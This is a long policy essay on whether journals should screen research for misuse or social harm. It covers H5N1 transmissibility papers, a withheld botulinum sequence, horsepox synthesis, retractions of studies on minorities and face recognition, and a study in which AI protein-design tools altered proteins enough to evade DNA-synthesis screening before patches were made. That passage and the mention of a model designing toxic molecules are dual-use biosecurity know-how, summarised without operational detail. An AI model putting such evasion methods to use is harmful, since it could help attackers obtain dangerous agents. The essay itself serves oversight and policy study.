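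Making that count would require separating the paused experiments from similar ones. Researchers at CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, found that studies that give a microbe new abilities often also remove some, using the same procedures. Researchers with US affiliations contributed to about half of the papers in each category between 2000 and mid-2022. The other half would be a natural comparison group for the pause. But even a clear drop in papers with US contributors would show the effect of stopping funding, which is a much stronger deterrent than an extra question from an editor.

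### How to measure a chilling effect

A before-and-after count without a comparison group can be badly misleading. In 2017 WHO published a list of bacteria that urgently needed new antibiotics. *The WHO's critical bacteria list* counted papers on three listed bacteria and three unlisted ones over the five years before and after the list appeared. Papers on all six increased. Someone who looked only at the listed bacteria might have credited WHO with a rise that was partly happening anyway. Such a count can also hide a chilling effect, because a field may keep growing while its researchers avoid one part of it.

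Suppose several journals adopt a harm rule for studies that compare ethnic groups. A researcher counts these studies, and also counts papers on a similar topic that the rule does not affect, such as differences between people within one group. The number of papers on the second topic grows by 20 per cent at every kind of outlet. The figures below are invented, and each paper counts once, even if it appears both as a preprint and in a journal.

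| Papers a year | Before | After | Expected after, at 20% growth | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected topic, journals with the rule | 200 | 180 | 240 | −60 |
| Affected topic, other journals and preprints only | 100 | 160 | 120 | +40 |
| **Affected topic, all outlets** | **300** | **340** | **360** | **−20** |
| Comparison topic, all outlets | 500 | 600 | – | – |

Of the 60 papers missing from journals with the rule, 40 moved to other outlets, either because authors got around the screen or because they simply preferred to go elsewhere. The other 20 are missing from all outlets and are the possible chilling effect. A critic who counted only the journals with the rule would report all 60 as missing. The total number of papers still rose by 40, so a defender of the rule who looked only at that figure would conclude that nothing was wrong.

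This estimate could be wrong for several reasons. The two topics might already have been growing at different rates, which the researcher can check by counting papers from several earlier years. News, an election or a funding decision might affect only one topic. Authors might also keep doing the same research but describe it in different words, so that a keyword search no longer finds it.

Researchers who leave the affected topic may switch to the comparison topic and be counted twice, as a loss in one and growth in the other. If everyone who left had switched, the true loss in the example would be 12 or 13 papers instead of 20.

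The length of the count also matters, because a paper published a year after the rule may come from a project that started three years before the rule. A count that stops too early will mostly show changes in where authors submit, and one that continues for many years will also reflect other events.

The most serious problem may be chance, because the number of papers on a topic varies from year to year even when the rules don't change. If papers arrived independently, chance could easily produce a difference of up to about 70 papers in counts of this size. The chilling effect in the example is only about 6 per cent, and the researcher would need about 24 times as many papers to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Narrow topics, such as the most dangerous virus experiments, may never have enough papers. A study that finds no significant drop in a small field is therefore poor evidence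 that nobody was deterred.

A researcher studying an AI conference would also have to choose the affected topic before looking at the results. Rules like the NeurIPS checklist apply to every paper, so there is no exempt topic for comparison. Such rules might affect face recognition more than optimisation theory, but the two fields also differ in funding, public attention and how fast companies hire their researchers.

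### Prudence or fear

Even a perfect count of missing papers would include those that a screen is meant to prevent. The National Academies survey has the same limitation, because its count of 69 life scientists who dropped a project over fears of bioterrorism does not separate dangerous projects from harmless ones.

Asking researchers why they avoided a topic is of limited help. A biologist who worries about misuse and also dreads the paperwork may not know which was the deciding reason. People also prefer to describe their motives in flattering terms, so they may call their fear responsibility or blame censorship when they gave up a weak project.

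Outsiders could judge the abandoned project instead of the researcher's motive for dropping it. An interviewer would ask each researcher for a short description of the planned work, remove the name, and mix it with descriptions of projects that went ahead. Specialists would rate the likely benefit and potential harm of each without knowing which projects had been abandoned. The restraint was probably prudent if most of the abandoned projects were risky and offered little benefit, but if they looked much like the others, the rule was preventing useful work.

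People may remember an abandoned project as better or safer than it was, so records made at the time would be more reliable than memory. Funders keep unsuccessful and withdrawn applications, and the National Academies chapter mentions one proposal that its authors withdrew from the National Institutes of Health after reviewers raised dual-use concerns. University biosafety committees and ethics boards also have files on studies that never went ahead. None of these records would include ideas that researchers dismissed before writing anything down. To find those, someone would have to interview the same researchers every year about what they plan to study next, starting before a new rule takes effect.

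## Case histories: papers on dangerous pathogens

Enough details of four cases in the life sciences became public for us to follow the decisions and ask whether screening changed the paper, the research or only the date of publication. Counts and surveys seldom show what editors decided about a particular paper, or why. All four cases are well known, so they are not typical of editors' decisions.

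### Two influenza papers, 2011–2012

In 2011 two research groups reported that they had separately altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. H5N1 had killed about 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin submitted his group's paper to *Nature*, and Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted his to *Science*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects but, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, did not know that the results were dual-use until the groups submitted their manuscripts.

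The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, whether the journals should publish. The board could only advise, and it changed its advice within months.

| Date | Who decided | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| December 2011 | NSABB, unanimously | Publish the main conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work |
| January 2012 | 39 influenza researchers | Pause experiments that make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals |
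| February 2012 | 22 participants at a WHO meeting | Publish in full, after explaining the research to the public and reviewing its safety |
| March 2012 | NSABB | Publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full (unanimous) and Fouchier's after further revision (12 votes to 6) |
| May and June 2012 | *Nature*, then *Science* | Publish |
| January 2013 | The influenza researchers | End the pause |

Board members explained their first recommendation in an article reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They wanted the world to know that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, so that governments could prepare for a natural pandemic. But they feared that the details would help someone make a similar virus on purpose, and they judged the possible harm to be unusually large. They therefore wanted to release what Bostrom would call the idea while withholding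 the data.

The plan depended on getting the missing details to people who could use them for public health. Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* reported that the editors of both journals reserved judgement until the government explained how it would do this. The government had no system for doing so. About five years earlier, the policy scholar John Steinbruner and his colleagues had studied a similar scenario and concluded that such a system would be necessary.

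#### Why nobody could deliver the redacted details

At the WHO meeting in Geneva, participants read the full and redacted versions under tight security and discussed how selective access might work. Somebody would have to set the criteria for access, judge each request, send the material securely and keep it confidential in laboratories around the world. Some participants also doubted that redaction would hide much, because the methods were not new and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. The group agreed that redaction was not viable for these two papers, given how urgently health officials needed the findings, but thought a system for selective access might be useful in future.

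The politics were also difficult. Most of the human deaths had occurred in Asia and the Middle East, and in *The fight over flu*, Fouchier and Osterhaus (2012) objected that the whole research community seemed to be following one country's advice. Under a 2011 international agreement, countries that supply influenza samples are supposed to share in the benefits of the research. The Congressional Research Service noted that some of those countries might become less willing to send samples if the United States restricted the results. According to *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity*, no single authority was both able and willing to decide who should see the details, because one laboratory was Dutch and one journal was British.

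#### Why the board changed its mind

The board gave its official reasons in NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). The researchers had revised and clarified their papers, and most members no longer thought the information would allow anyone to cause harm in the near term. One clarification, according to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012), was that the altered virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. New evidence about the virus's evolution in nature also made the findings look more useful for surveillance. Members worried that withholding them would damage international cooperation, and they had received a classified security briefing.

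Six of the 18 voting members thought Fouchier's revised paper would enable misuse in the near term. They also doubted that health agencies could make much use of the findings soon, because existing surveillance was too slow to catch a dangerous strain before it spread. According to the draft report, such assessments rest on "informed but subjective judgments".

The failure to find a controlled way to share the details may have mattered as much as the revisions. When the board asked about progress in March, it learned that officials had not found a workable system. *One Study, Two Paths* quotes Ken Berns, a board member, as saying that "no agency was willing to take it on". By then the realistic choices were to publish the papers in full or not at all. We cannot tell how many members would still have preferred redaction if somebody had been ready to run a controlled-access system, but the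 whole board, including the dissenters, continued to call for one.

The board still advised that Fouchier's paper leave out any further information that would help someone make a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. Michael Osterholm, one of the members who wanted to withhold the paper, complained that the board had "just kicked the can down the road to the next manuscript", according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*. Fouchier also had to get a Dutch export licence before *Science* could publish the paper.

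*Research on potential of bird flu virus to spread between humans* (Kmietowicz, 2012) reported that *Nature* had held Kawaoka's paper back for five months. The journal commissioned its own risk assessment, which recommended full publication. Its editors then announced that for the foreseeable future they would not redact papers or restrict them to selected readers, although they could still reject them. *One of two nearly censored bird flu papers published* (Government Executive, 2012) quotes their reasons: that leaving out key methods or results prevents proper peer review and follow-up research, that they could not imagine a sensible test for choosing the readers, and that they did not expect university laboratories to keep a secret for long.

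Screening mainly delayed publication of the two papers. It also led the authors to clarify their findings, but the findings that had caused the alarm were still published.

#### The researchers' pause

The dispute had a larger effect on research that was still under way. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop for 60 days any work that made H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, and to stop experiments with live versions that already spread between ferrets. The pause lasted about a year, according to Epstein (2025) in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. Other H5N1 research continued. No journal had asked for the pause. The researchers defended their work as safe and important, but stopped because of the public controversy, which the review of the manuscripts had helped to start. The pause probably delayed some experiments,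 but it ended without a ban on the research.

### A botulinum toxin with a missing sequence

In the botulinum case of 2013, the researchers themselves asked the journal to let them publish without placing the new toxin's genetic sequence in a public database. They worked at California's health department and believed that no existing antitoxin would work against the toxin. Lewis and colleagues explain that the sequence could have made it easier for an attacker to obtain the toxin. The journal agreed, and an accompanying article explained the dual-use concerns.

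This redaction was much simpler than the one the NSABB had proposed for H5N1. It removed only one clearly defined piece of data, and readers could still learn that the toxin existed and why it seemed dangerous. Those who needed the missing data most urgently worked in specialist laboratories, which could test the bacterial strain itself. Botulinum toxin was already on the US list of tightly regulated agents, so officials had vetted American laboratories that worked with it. For H5N1, by contrast, health agencies in many countries needed to know which genetic changes to look for.

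The 2017 National Academies committee notes that the belief about antitoxins turned out to be wrong. A draft genome of the strain was public by the end of 2014, little more than a year after the original papers.

If there was no treatment, the researchers had a reasonable case for withholding the sequence, but other scientists also needed it most at that point to develop one. A journal that accepts such a request could set a date for reviewing it and meanwhile ask an independent laboratory to test the claim that no treatment exists. Here the researchers' caution changed what the papers contained only for a while, and it does not seem to have changed their research, which they had already finished.

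Editors have occasionally decided for themselves whether to make similar cuts. Kenneth Oye of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described two examples at the 2025 National Academies workshop. Barbara Jasny, an editor at *Science*, received a paper on gene drives, genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population. Her journal had no specific policy to guide her, so she consulted several experts, including federal law enforcement, and decided to limit the information published. An editor at *Nature* weighed the risks of a paper on making opiates in yeast and left it intact. Oye thought this informal approach worked reasonably well if the editors and authors were trustworthy. It also made the result depend heavily on which editor received the paper.

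### The horsepox synthesis

In 2016 Canadian researchers told a WHO advisory committee that they had made horsepox virus from synthetic DNA (Berger, 2024). Horsepox had disappeared from nature and does not threaten people, but it is a close relative of the virus that causes smallpox, a disease eradicated by 1980. Critics feared that publishing the methods would make it easier to recreate smallpox. Noyce and Evans, who did the work, accept in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (2018) that it was dual-use research of concern for this reason.

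MIT Media Lab's *A controversial virus study reveals a critical flaw* reports that several people wrote to journals urging them not to publish the paper. *Science* and *Nature Communications* declined it. *Science* told the authors that the paper offered readers too little new biology to justify the administrative burden of a dual-use case. This decision would be hard to classify in a count of refusals, because the editors weighed scientific interest against the burden of screening rather than simply concluding that the paper was too dangerous.

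*PLOS ONE*, which selects papers more for sound methods than for novelty, published the horsepox paper in January 2018, after the publisher's dual-use committee concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence expert at George Mason University, called this conclusion "woefully insufficient" in Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018). He thought the committee had understated the risks and overstated the benefits, even though he and others had warned the publisher beforehand. The researchers had suggested that their work might lead to better vaccines and cancer treatments. Koblentz replied that nobody needed it to make new smallpox vaccines and that the promised benefits were "illusory", according to CIDRAP's *Step-by-step horsepox study stokes dual-use controversy*.

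Part of this dispute was about facts, such as whether existing vaccines were good enough and how much the paper added to known methods. The committee could have made the disagreement clearer by answering specific questions in public. NSABB's draft report of 2012 had supplied four, originally for influenza research:

- Could the result cause substantial harm to a population?
- Could the harm happen soon?
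- Are countermeasures missing, scarce or unreliable?
- Could someone misuse the result with little extra information and readily available skills and materials?

A committee can answer the first three questions in general terms without revealing much, but a detailed answer to the fourth could show an attacker what is missing.

No regulator had settled the matter earlier. A private company had paid for the research, which took place outside the United States, so US dual-use rules did not apply. NTI's *Risky Business* adds that those rules would probably not have covered federally funded researchers in the United States either, because horsepox was not on the list of agents. David Evans, who led the work, had spoken to the Canadian authorities. But in ContagionLive's *Mail-Ordering Your Way to Horsepox*, Koblentz said that, as far as he understood, nobody had systematically reviewed the wider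 dual-use implications before the experiment. He thought the experiment should not have been done.

Screening affected where the paper appeared and probably when. More than a year passed between the WHO meeting and publication, though writing and ordinary peer review would have taken some of that time anyway. The methods were published, and by then the virus already existed. The paper needed only one journal to accept it, as in the earlier calculation about resubmission. Withholding it permanently could have protected only the details, because news that the synthesis was possible had been out since the WHO committee heard about it.

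### AI-designed proteins and managed access

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) used the kind of system that the H5N1 advisers had wanted. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen for sequences from dangerous organisms. The researchers tested whether freely available AI design tools could change proteins of concern enough for the software to miss them. The software could not reliably detect the altered versions. The researchers then developed and deployed patches that greatly improved detection of the versions most likely to keep their original function.

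Microsoft researchers led the project, and Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* reports that the team designed the restrictions as part of preparing the manuscript. The team sorted its data and code into tiers by potential hazard and arranged for the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, to manage access. Researchers who want restricted material apply to IBBIS with their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether they are legitimate scientists doing relevant work.

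These arrangements resolve several of the problems that caused the H5N1 plan to fail. They include an application process, a committee to judge requests and an organisation willing to run both. Because IBBIS is not a government agency, foreign researchers may also find its decisions easier to accept, although they still have to trust the committee's judgement of which projects are relevant.

The problem was also easier. The main defenders were DNA synthesis companies, and the researchers could give them the patches without releasing everything to the public. In 2012, health agencies had no equivalent of a patch and needed the sensitive findings themselves. The availability of patches makes the protein case similar to the software flaws discussed earlier. However, a company that has not installed them remains vulnerable, and attackers can learn from the published paper that the weakness exists.

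Managed access is also unlikely to stop a capable team that can repeat the work. Lynda Stuart, who co-chaired a National Academies study of AI in the life sciences, said at the 2025 workshop that withholding a model's training data makes the model less useful to legitimate researchers, while a determined attacker could retrain it on other data. The protein researchers used open-source tools, so restricting their files may only slow a capable team. The restrictions should be a greater obstacle to people who could run finished code but not write it.

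Journals would struggle to pay for storage and vetting for every sensitive paper, and many university groups have much less money than Microsoft. If authors have to fund the service themselves, those without rich sponsors may publish in full or give up on the paper.

IBBIS does not seem to have published figures on how people have used the system since October 2025, such as how many applied, how many the committee refused, how long decisions took and whether anyone passed material on. Without those figures, we know that managed access can be enough for a leading journal to publish a paper, but not whether it protects the material or serves the researchers who need it. The precautions clearly changed what the team released, but there is little sign that they changed the research question, since the aim from the start was to find and fix a weakness.

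### Late review and early review

Reviewers who first see a project as a finished manuscript cannot make the experiment safer or suggest a different one. The virus or the code already exists, and colleagues may have heard the results at meetings. According to the 2017 National Academies report, the National Research Council's Fink committee gave this reason in 2004 for reviewing research at its earliest stages. The report also says that scientists' careers depend on publishing, which makes everyone reluctant to impose restrictions once the research is finished.

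Late restrictions can also fail through mistakes. Sean Ekins, who runs a drug-discovery company, told the 2025 workshop about an article describing how his team had used its AI model to design toxic molecules. Reviewers had raised concerns and there had been efforts to censor the article, but it went online by accident and stayed freely available for a month. People later contacted him wanting to use the technology for malicious purposes, and he refused. Ekins had no training in dual-use issues and, as the company's owner, no one to oversee him, so a short conversation at the planning stage might have helped him more than any later edit.

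At the design stage, a reviewer can ask whether a safer experiment would answer the same question. The NSABB's draft report recommends considering such alternatives at the outset and checking again throughout the project. Reviewers can check a whole portfolio without restricting much of it. After the US government adopted a dual-use policy in March 2012, NIH examined 785 projects that used the pathogens and toxins listed in the policy. It classed ten as dual-use research of concern, seven of them on influenza.

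In 2017 the US health department introduced a stricter review of proposals for research on possible pandemic pathogens, requiring officials outside the funding agency to assess them before they could receive money. Epstein reports that these officials reviewed only four proposals in about seven years. They approved two with changes to reduce the risks and increase the benefits, allowed funding for only the less dangerous parts of another, and rejected the fourth. These decisions affected the research itself much more than months of argument affected the H5N1 papers, whose main findings were still published.

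But four is suspiciously few. In 63 of 361 responses to a survey that Epstein cites, biosafety professionals said their institutions did research that might create enhanced pandemic pathogens. Several may have worked at the same institution, and some may have misunderstood the definition, but otherwise most such research was escaping review.

Scientists also object that nobody can know the result of an experiment in advance. Epstein replies that a rule meant to prevent dangerous experiments has to rely on reasonable expectations, since waiting for the result would defeat its purpose. This argument is convincing when researchers set out to make a virus more transmissible, but less helpful when they find something dangerous by chance.

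The four cases show how much a check at the proposal stage can miss. Epstein judges that the 2012 policy would have covered the H5N1 experiments if it had existed when the researchers proposed them. It would not have covered the horsepox work, which was privately funded and used a virus the policy did not list. A reviewer could hardly have predicted the discovery of the botulinum toxin from a research plan. The protein study was done mostly on computers, so a rule based on listed microbes and laboratory experiments would not obviously have applied. Journals therefore still need to check papers before publication, even if funders catch more dangerous experiments before they begin.

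Funders could make that last check easier by agreeing on a publication plan with researchers at the start. The 2012 US policy listed decisions about how to communicate results as one way to reduce risk. The plan could cover which findings would need extra review, who would hold any withheld data and when to reconsider the restrictions. An editor would then receive a paper with a workable arrangement in place, as *Science* did in 2025.

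US export rules exempt fundamental research, but the Congressional Research Service warned that a project loses this exemption if its government funding requires a security review before publication. Its researchers might then need a licence to share results with foreign colleagues, including those in their own laboratory.

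## Case histories: papers about human groups

In the influenza dispute, a government panel published its reasons and its vote. Editors handling papers about human groups have mostly published short retraction notices, which give an official reason but not the discussion behind it. Critics often suspect that the official reason hides a worry about harm or a political motive.

### The argument over the 2022 guidance

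*Nature Human Behaviour*, a Springer Nature journal, presented the publisher's guidance on human groups in an August 2022 editorial. The editors mainly argued that ethics boards protect only a study's participants. In *'Grimpact'* (2024), the psychologist Alon Zivony gives the example of a researcher who tells Jewish participants that he expects them to be especially keen on money. He could face a complaint to the board, but the board can do little if he treats them politely and publishes the same stereotype as a finding.

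The editors promised to use the guidance "cautiously and judiciously" and to consult ethics experts and advocacy groups where needed. They also wrote that no research should be discouraged simply because it is controversial, and that this mattered as much as preventing harm.

Critics thought the guidance was too vague for such promises to mean much. In Quillette's *The Fall of ‘Nature’*, the social psychologist Bo Winegard asked whether it would be sexist to report that men outnumber women at the highest levels of mathematical ability. The guidance has no examples that settle this. A milder critique in The Conversation accepts that science can harm social groups and that academic freedom has limits. But it points out that governments use research to decide who gets which rights, so people with an interest in the outcome can describe almost any unwelcome finding as undermining someone's rights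 or dignity.

Editors also have no special skill in predicting social effects. Winegard's example is a finding that gay men are on average more promiscuous than straight men. Publishing it might reinforce a stereotype, or lead to health campaigns that reduce infections. In the experiments described earlier, members of the public overestimated harmful reactions, and editors may do the same.

The promise to consult advocacy groups worried some critics further. In *Ideological Mandates in Publishing* (2022), Medhini Urs, then a doctoral student in cognitive science, called it a conflict of interest. Winegard asked how people on the left would react if a journal consulted anti-abortion campaigners about a paper on abortion and wellbeing. The psychologist Steven Pinker announced he would no longer review for the journal, publish in it or cite it.

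Springer Nature's best reply was that critics had misunderstood what the guidance covers. According to The College Fix's *Nature journal defends decision to avoid scientific research that causes ‘harm’*, a spokesperson said it was guidance, not policy, and concerned researchers' assumptions and how they draw conclusions. Results "should be shared no matter what they are", provided the research was ethical. According to Why Evolution Is True's *Day 2 of USC conference on ideology in science* (2025), a post on a blog critical of the guidance, the journal's chief editor, Stavroula Kousta, made a similar distinction in a January 2025 talk and suggested publishing a commentary or editorial alongside a risky paper. On this reading, an editor could ask Winegard's imagined authors to remove a claim that men are naturally superior but would still publish their results.

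But *Editorial Principles and Guidance* itself does not include this exemption for results. It lets editors refuse any content in severe cases. Results and conclusions are also hard to separate, since many papers state both in the title. The publisher could settle much of the argument by adding the exemption to the guidance, along with examples of papers it would and would not accept.

The critics' best reply is that journals can already reject bad science without predicting harm. The Conversation gives the example of Edward Clarke, a Harvard professor in the late 19th century who claimed that higher education damaged women's fertility. His book has been credited with deepening opposition to admitting women to universities, but its real fault was poor evidence, since women would have wanted to know if he had been right. This argument is strong when the people described can use the finding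 themselves, but much weaker when the finding mainly helps others act against them, as with a method for identifying members of a minority by their faces.

Zivony thinks the guidance is vague and could let in political bias, but he supports asking for stronger evidence when a claim could hurt many people, as regulators do before a new drug goes on sale. But if editors demand more evidence for a difference between groups than for the absence of one, the published literature will understate real differences, even if each decision looks reasonable. Editors could avoid this by holding every paper on a sensitive topic to the same higher standard, whatever its results.

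### A paper on female mentors

On 17 November 2020, *Nature Communications* published a study of junior researchers and their senior co-authors. It reported that female junior researchers with more female mentors tended to have lower impact later. Two days later the journal added a note alerting readers to criticism of the paper, and on 21 December the authors retracted it.

In their *Retraction Note* (2020), AlShebli, Makovi and Rahwan give problems with the paper's method as the reason for the retraction. They had treated co-authorship as a sign of mentorship and measured a mentor's quality by citations and professional connections. Three independent experts agreed with critics that co-authorship was a poor measure of mentorship, and noted that nobody had validated the measure of quality. The authors still believed their findings about co-authorship, but expressed deep regret that the paper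 had "caused pain on an individual level".

Many critics had objected to both the paper's method and its message. In *Mentorship is not co-authorship* (2021), Lana Garmire, a computational medicine researcher at the University of Michigan, mentioned the widespread criticism of the paper's sexism and then explained why its measure was wrong.

Reviewers raised some of the same concerns in the first round of peer review, according to the journal's editorial *Regarding mentorship* (2020), so the flaw was not a pretext invented after the outcry. The authors responded by adding a survey, and the editors accepted the revised paper. Until readers objected, the editors thought the survey had dealt with the weakness. We cannot tell whether anyone would have reopened the case if the paper had found that female mentors were especially helpful. Other studies that treat co-authorship as mentorship would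 make a useful comparison, particularly any with more welcome conclusions.

The editors wrote that discomfort with a paper's conclusions should not by itself lead to retraction. But they also apologised for any unintended harm and drew up internal guidelines for such papers, which committed them to considering the perspectives of the groups concerned. Although the journal retracted the paper over its method, the retraction led it to screen more carefully for harm, 20 months before the publisher-wide guidance appeared.

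### Research on gender dysphoria

In March 2023 *Archives of Sexual Behavior*, another Springer Nature journal, published a survey of parents by Suzanna Diaz and Michael Bailey. It reported 1,655 possible cases of "rapid onset gender dysphoria". According to this disputed theory, some adolescents come to believe they are transgender partly because of social influences. In an open letter of 5 May, hundreds of activists and several transgender organisations demanded that the publisher retract the paper and remove the journal's editor.

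According to the *Retraction Note*, Diaz and Bailey (2023) was retracted in June because the parents had not given written informed consent to take part in scholarly research or to have their answers published in a peer-reviewed article. The publisher removed a table and the supplementary material to protect their privacy. Diaz and Bailey disagreed with the retraction, and Bailey believes the motive was ideological.

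In a passage quoted by TheBlaze, a conservative outlet, the survey told parents that the results would appear on a website. Parents who answered therefore expected some form of publication, but they had not agreed to a journal article. SEGM (2023), a group critical of medical transition for minors, questions the publisher's reason and says that the open letter had instead complained about the lack of ethics board approval. The timing suggests that the letter prompted the investigation, but it doesn't show that the consent problem wasn't real or that the publisher would have ignored it in a less controversial paper.

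Someone could test Bailey's complaint about unequal treatment by taking a random sample of survey papers from the same journal, checking what their participants had agreed to, and counting how many broke the same rule without being retracted. If many did, his complaint would be much stronger.

Readers could still find the paper after its retraction, because a journal whose publishing society Bailey had co-founded republished it. *PLOS ONE* had instead corrected an earlier paper on the same theory. After a new review, its editors replaced that paper with a version that had a revised title, abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, as the *Correction* to Littman (2019) explains. The results stayed the same, apart from a few missing values added to one table. Revising the framing this way is close to what Springer Nature later said its guidance was for. It would not have solved a consent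 problem, but it might have suited the paper on mentors, whose authors could have presented it as a study of co-authorship.

#### A refused commentary

Critics of the guidance have also cited a refusal in 2024. Bailey had written a commentary attacking the retraction for a special issue of *Current Psychology*, another Springer Nature journal. The journal accepted it in May but withdrew the acceptance in August, after its chief editors talked to the publisher's Research Integrity Group. The editors told Bailey that it was an opinion piece and not original research, according to Retraction Watch's *Editor resigns after he says publisher blocked criticism* (2024). The publisher instead cited concerns about the accuracy of some statements, which it did not identify. Christopher Ferguson, who had invited the piece as a guest editor, resigned from the editorial board.

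The first reason is unconvincing, because Ferguson had told Bailey in July that the journal had reclassified the piece as a commentary. The second might be sound, but outsiders cannot check it. In *Reporting Out from the “Censorship in STEM” Conference* (2025), Alice Dreger presents the case as evidence that the publisher stops papers that have passed peer review. It did stop this one, but neither reason concerned harm to a group, and the piece criticised the publisher, so the case is better evidence of a conflict of interest than of how editors use the guidance. A publisher in that position could ask an independent editor to decide.

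#### A formal finding in Norway

A retraction in November 2026 is much better documented. The paper, in *European Child & Adolescent Psychiatry*, described children and adolescents referred to Norway's national gender clinic. The *Retraction Note* to Nyquist, Torgersen and colleagues (2026) cites an investigation by a research integrity commission, which found that the researchers had used clinical records without patients' consent, an exemption from confidentiality or the necessary ethical approvals. The journal removed the article's content. Two authors agreed with the retraction, and the others did not respond.

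Teknisk Ukeblad's *Transpersoner samtykket ikke til forskning* reports that the complaint came from a patient organisation and a statistics expert. The commission also reported that several patients had recognised themselves in two of the group's publications. The researchers maintained that their work was quality assurance, which doesn't require consent in Norway, and five of them appealed, according to Retraction Watch's *Researchers appeal misconduct finding over studies of trans youth* (2026). The commission examined where quality assurance ends and research begins and gave its reasons, so the stated ground doesn't rest only on the word of a publisher under public pressure. People may still disagree about where that line falls.

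### Why notices seldom mention harm

Zivony lists three other papers that critics attacked as stigmatising and journals later retracted. One relied on very low estimates of average IQ in some African countries, one called female surgeons unprofessional for posting personal photographs, and one linked higher body weight to dishonesty. The retraction notices mentioned only flaws in method. He explains that the retraction guidelines of the Committee on Publication Ethics, which many journals follow, don't include harm to society as a reason. (The lead author of the first paper was Cory Clark, whose surveys on self-censorship and predicted harm appear earlier, and Winegard was a co-author.)

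Harm occasionally appears in a retraction notice as part of a complaint. In 2024 the journal *Clinical Case Reports* withdrew a report about two transsexual siblings and their father after readers raised concerns about consent, method and "potentially stigmatizing content". According to the notice, *Withdrawal* (2024), the publisher's investigation found that the author had not properly obtained consent.

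Zivony found one near exception. Researchers retracted their study of fatal police shootings in the United States because people kept using it to argue that policing had no racial bias. He treats this as a retraction over harm. But critics had also said that the analysis was too flawed to support the conclusions, so even here it is hard to separate harm from scientific error as grounds for retraction.

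Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, compares some retractions to the conviction of the gangster Al Capone for tax evasion. In these cases, he says, people who object to a paper for political reasons look for a technical fault and use it to force a retraction. According to Dreger, Oransky also thinks journals retract far too few papers, about 1 in 500 when they should retract closer to 1 in 50. If he is right, at least nine in ten papers that deserve retraction are not retracted, and critics who search hard enough will often find a real fault in a paper they dislike. The stated reason for a retraction can then be true even though the critics chose the paper for political reasons.

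A retraction for a real fault is justified whatever the complainants wanted, but a journal that looks for faults only after a campaign will treat unpopular findings more harshly than popular ones. Routine checks of consent and methods in randomly chosen papers would reduce the difference. Jonathan Rauch, another critic of the guidance, would instead reserve retraction for fraud, according to *Censorship in the Sciences* (2025), by Crable, Jussim and colleagues. That would protect unpopular papers but leave the Norwegian patients with little recourse.

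### DNA and faces of Chinese minorities

Journals have retracted many genetic studies of Uyghurs, Tibetans and other minorities in China. In 2021 two Springer Nature journals retracted papers that used Uyghurs' DNA, after questions about whether the subjects had fully consented. One, based on 689 Uyghur men, tried to predict height from DNA, and the other tried to predict facial features, according to the blog For Better Science (2021). Li Caixia, chief forensic scientist at China's Ministry of Public Security, was among the authors, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Two scientific journals retract articles involving Chinese DNA research*. Li objected to a retraction on behalf of all the co-authors. Later that year one of the journals, *Human Genetics*, retracted a paper based on samples from nearly 38,000 men, according to The Intercept's *Journal Retracts Paper Based on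 DNA of Vulnerable Chinese Minorities* (2021).

Yves Moreau, a computational geneticist at the Catholic University of Leuven, prompted several of these investigations. In February 2024 a Wiley journal retracted 18 papers that he had identified as suspicious. The official reason was "inconsistencies between the consent documentation and the research reported", as quoted by the Brazilian science magazine *Pesquisa FAPESP*, but the *Guardian*'s headline was *Genetics journal retracts 18 papers from China due to human rights concerns* (Hawkins, 2024). Moreau also saw DNA collection as part of a system of social control. A DNA database can help police trace someone who never gave a sample if a relative did.

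The case closest to AI research is a face-recognition study that the Wiley journal *WIREs Data Mining and Knowledge Discovery* published online in August 2018. Four researchers in China and one in Australia used more than 7,000 photographs of 300 Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean students at a Chinese university. According to Coda Story, they found that software could predict ethnicity effectively from T-shaped regions of the face. The Chinese government funded the study, and the researchers wrote that face recognition had "great application potential in border control, customs check, and public security". Few people noticed the study until the end of May 2019, when Os Keyes, a doctoral student, posted the abstract on Twitter.

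Critics objected to the method's purpose, but the official action concerned how the researchers had obtained the data. Wiley issued an *Expression of Concern* (2020), which warns readers about a paper but leaves it in place. According to the Reuters journalist Kirsty Needham, Curtin University in Australia later concluded that its academic should have sought ethics approval, and it asked Wiley to retract the paper. In March 2024, Wiley issued a corrected *Expression of Concern* (2024) with new information from a third party. By then the paper had been out for more than five years, long enough for anyone who wanted the method to copy it.

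### What a consent rule catches

For the DNA papers, checking consent was a fairly good substitute for a harm test. The authorities that might use the research against a minority could also make it dangerous to refuse to give DNA, so doubtful consent and danger to the group tended to occur together. Editors could act on the consent problem without judging Chinese policing, a judgment that would have been much harder to defend to the authors.

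The substitute works less well for AI, where researchers can often use photographs that are already online. The first row below is the face-recognition study as Curtin described it, and the others are invented.

| Study | Would a consent rule stop it? | Would a harm test raise concern? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising minority students, without ethics approval | Yes | Yes |
| The same study, with approval and freely given consent | No | Yes |
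| The same method, using public photographs | Often not | Yes |
| Diagnosing a rare disease from patients' photographs, without consent | Yes | Probably not |

For the study in the second row, the consent of 300 students cannot cover every Uyghur whom a camera might later pick out. An editor who wanted to stop that study would have to object openly to its likely use.

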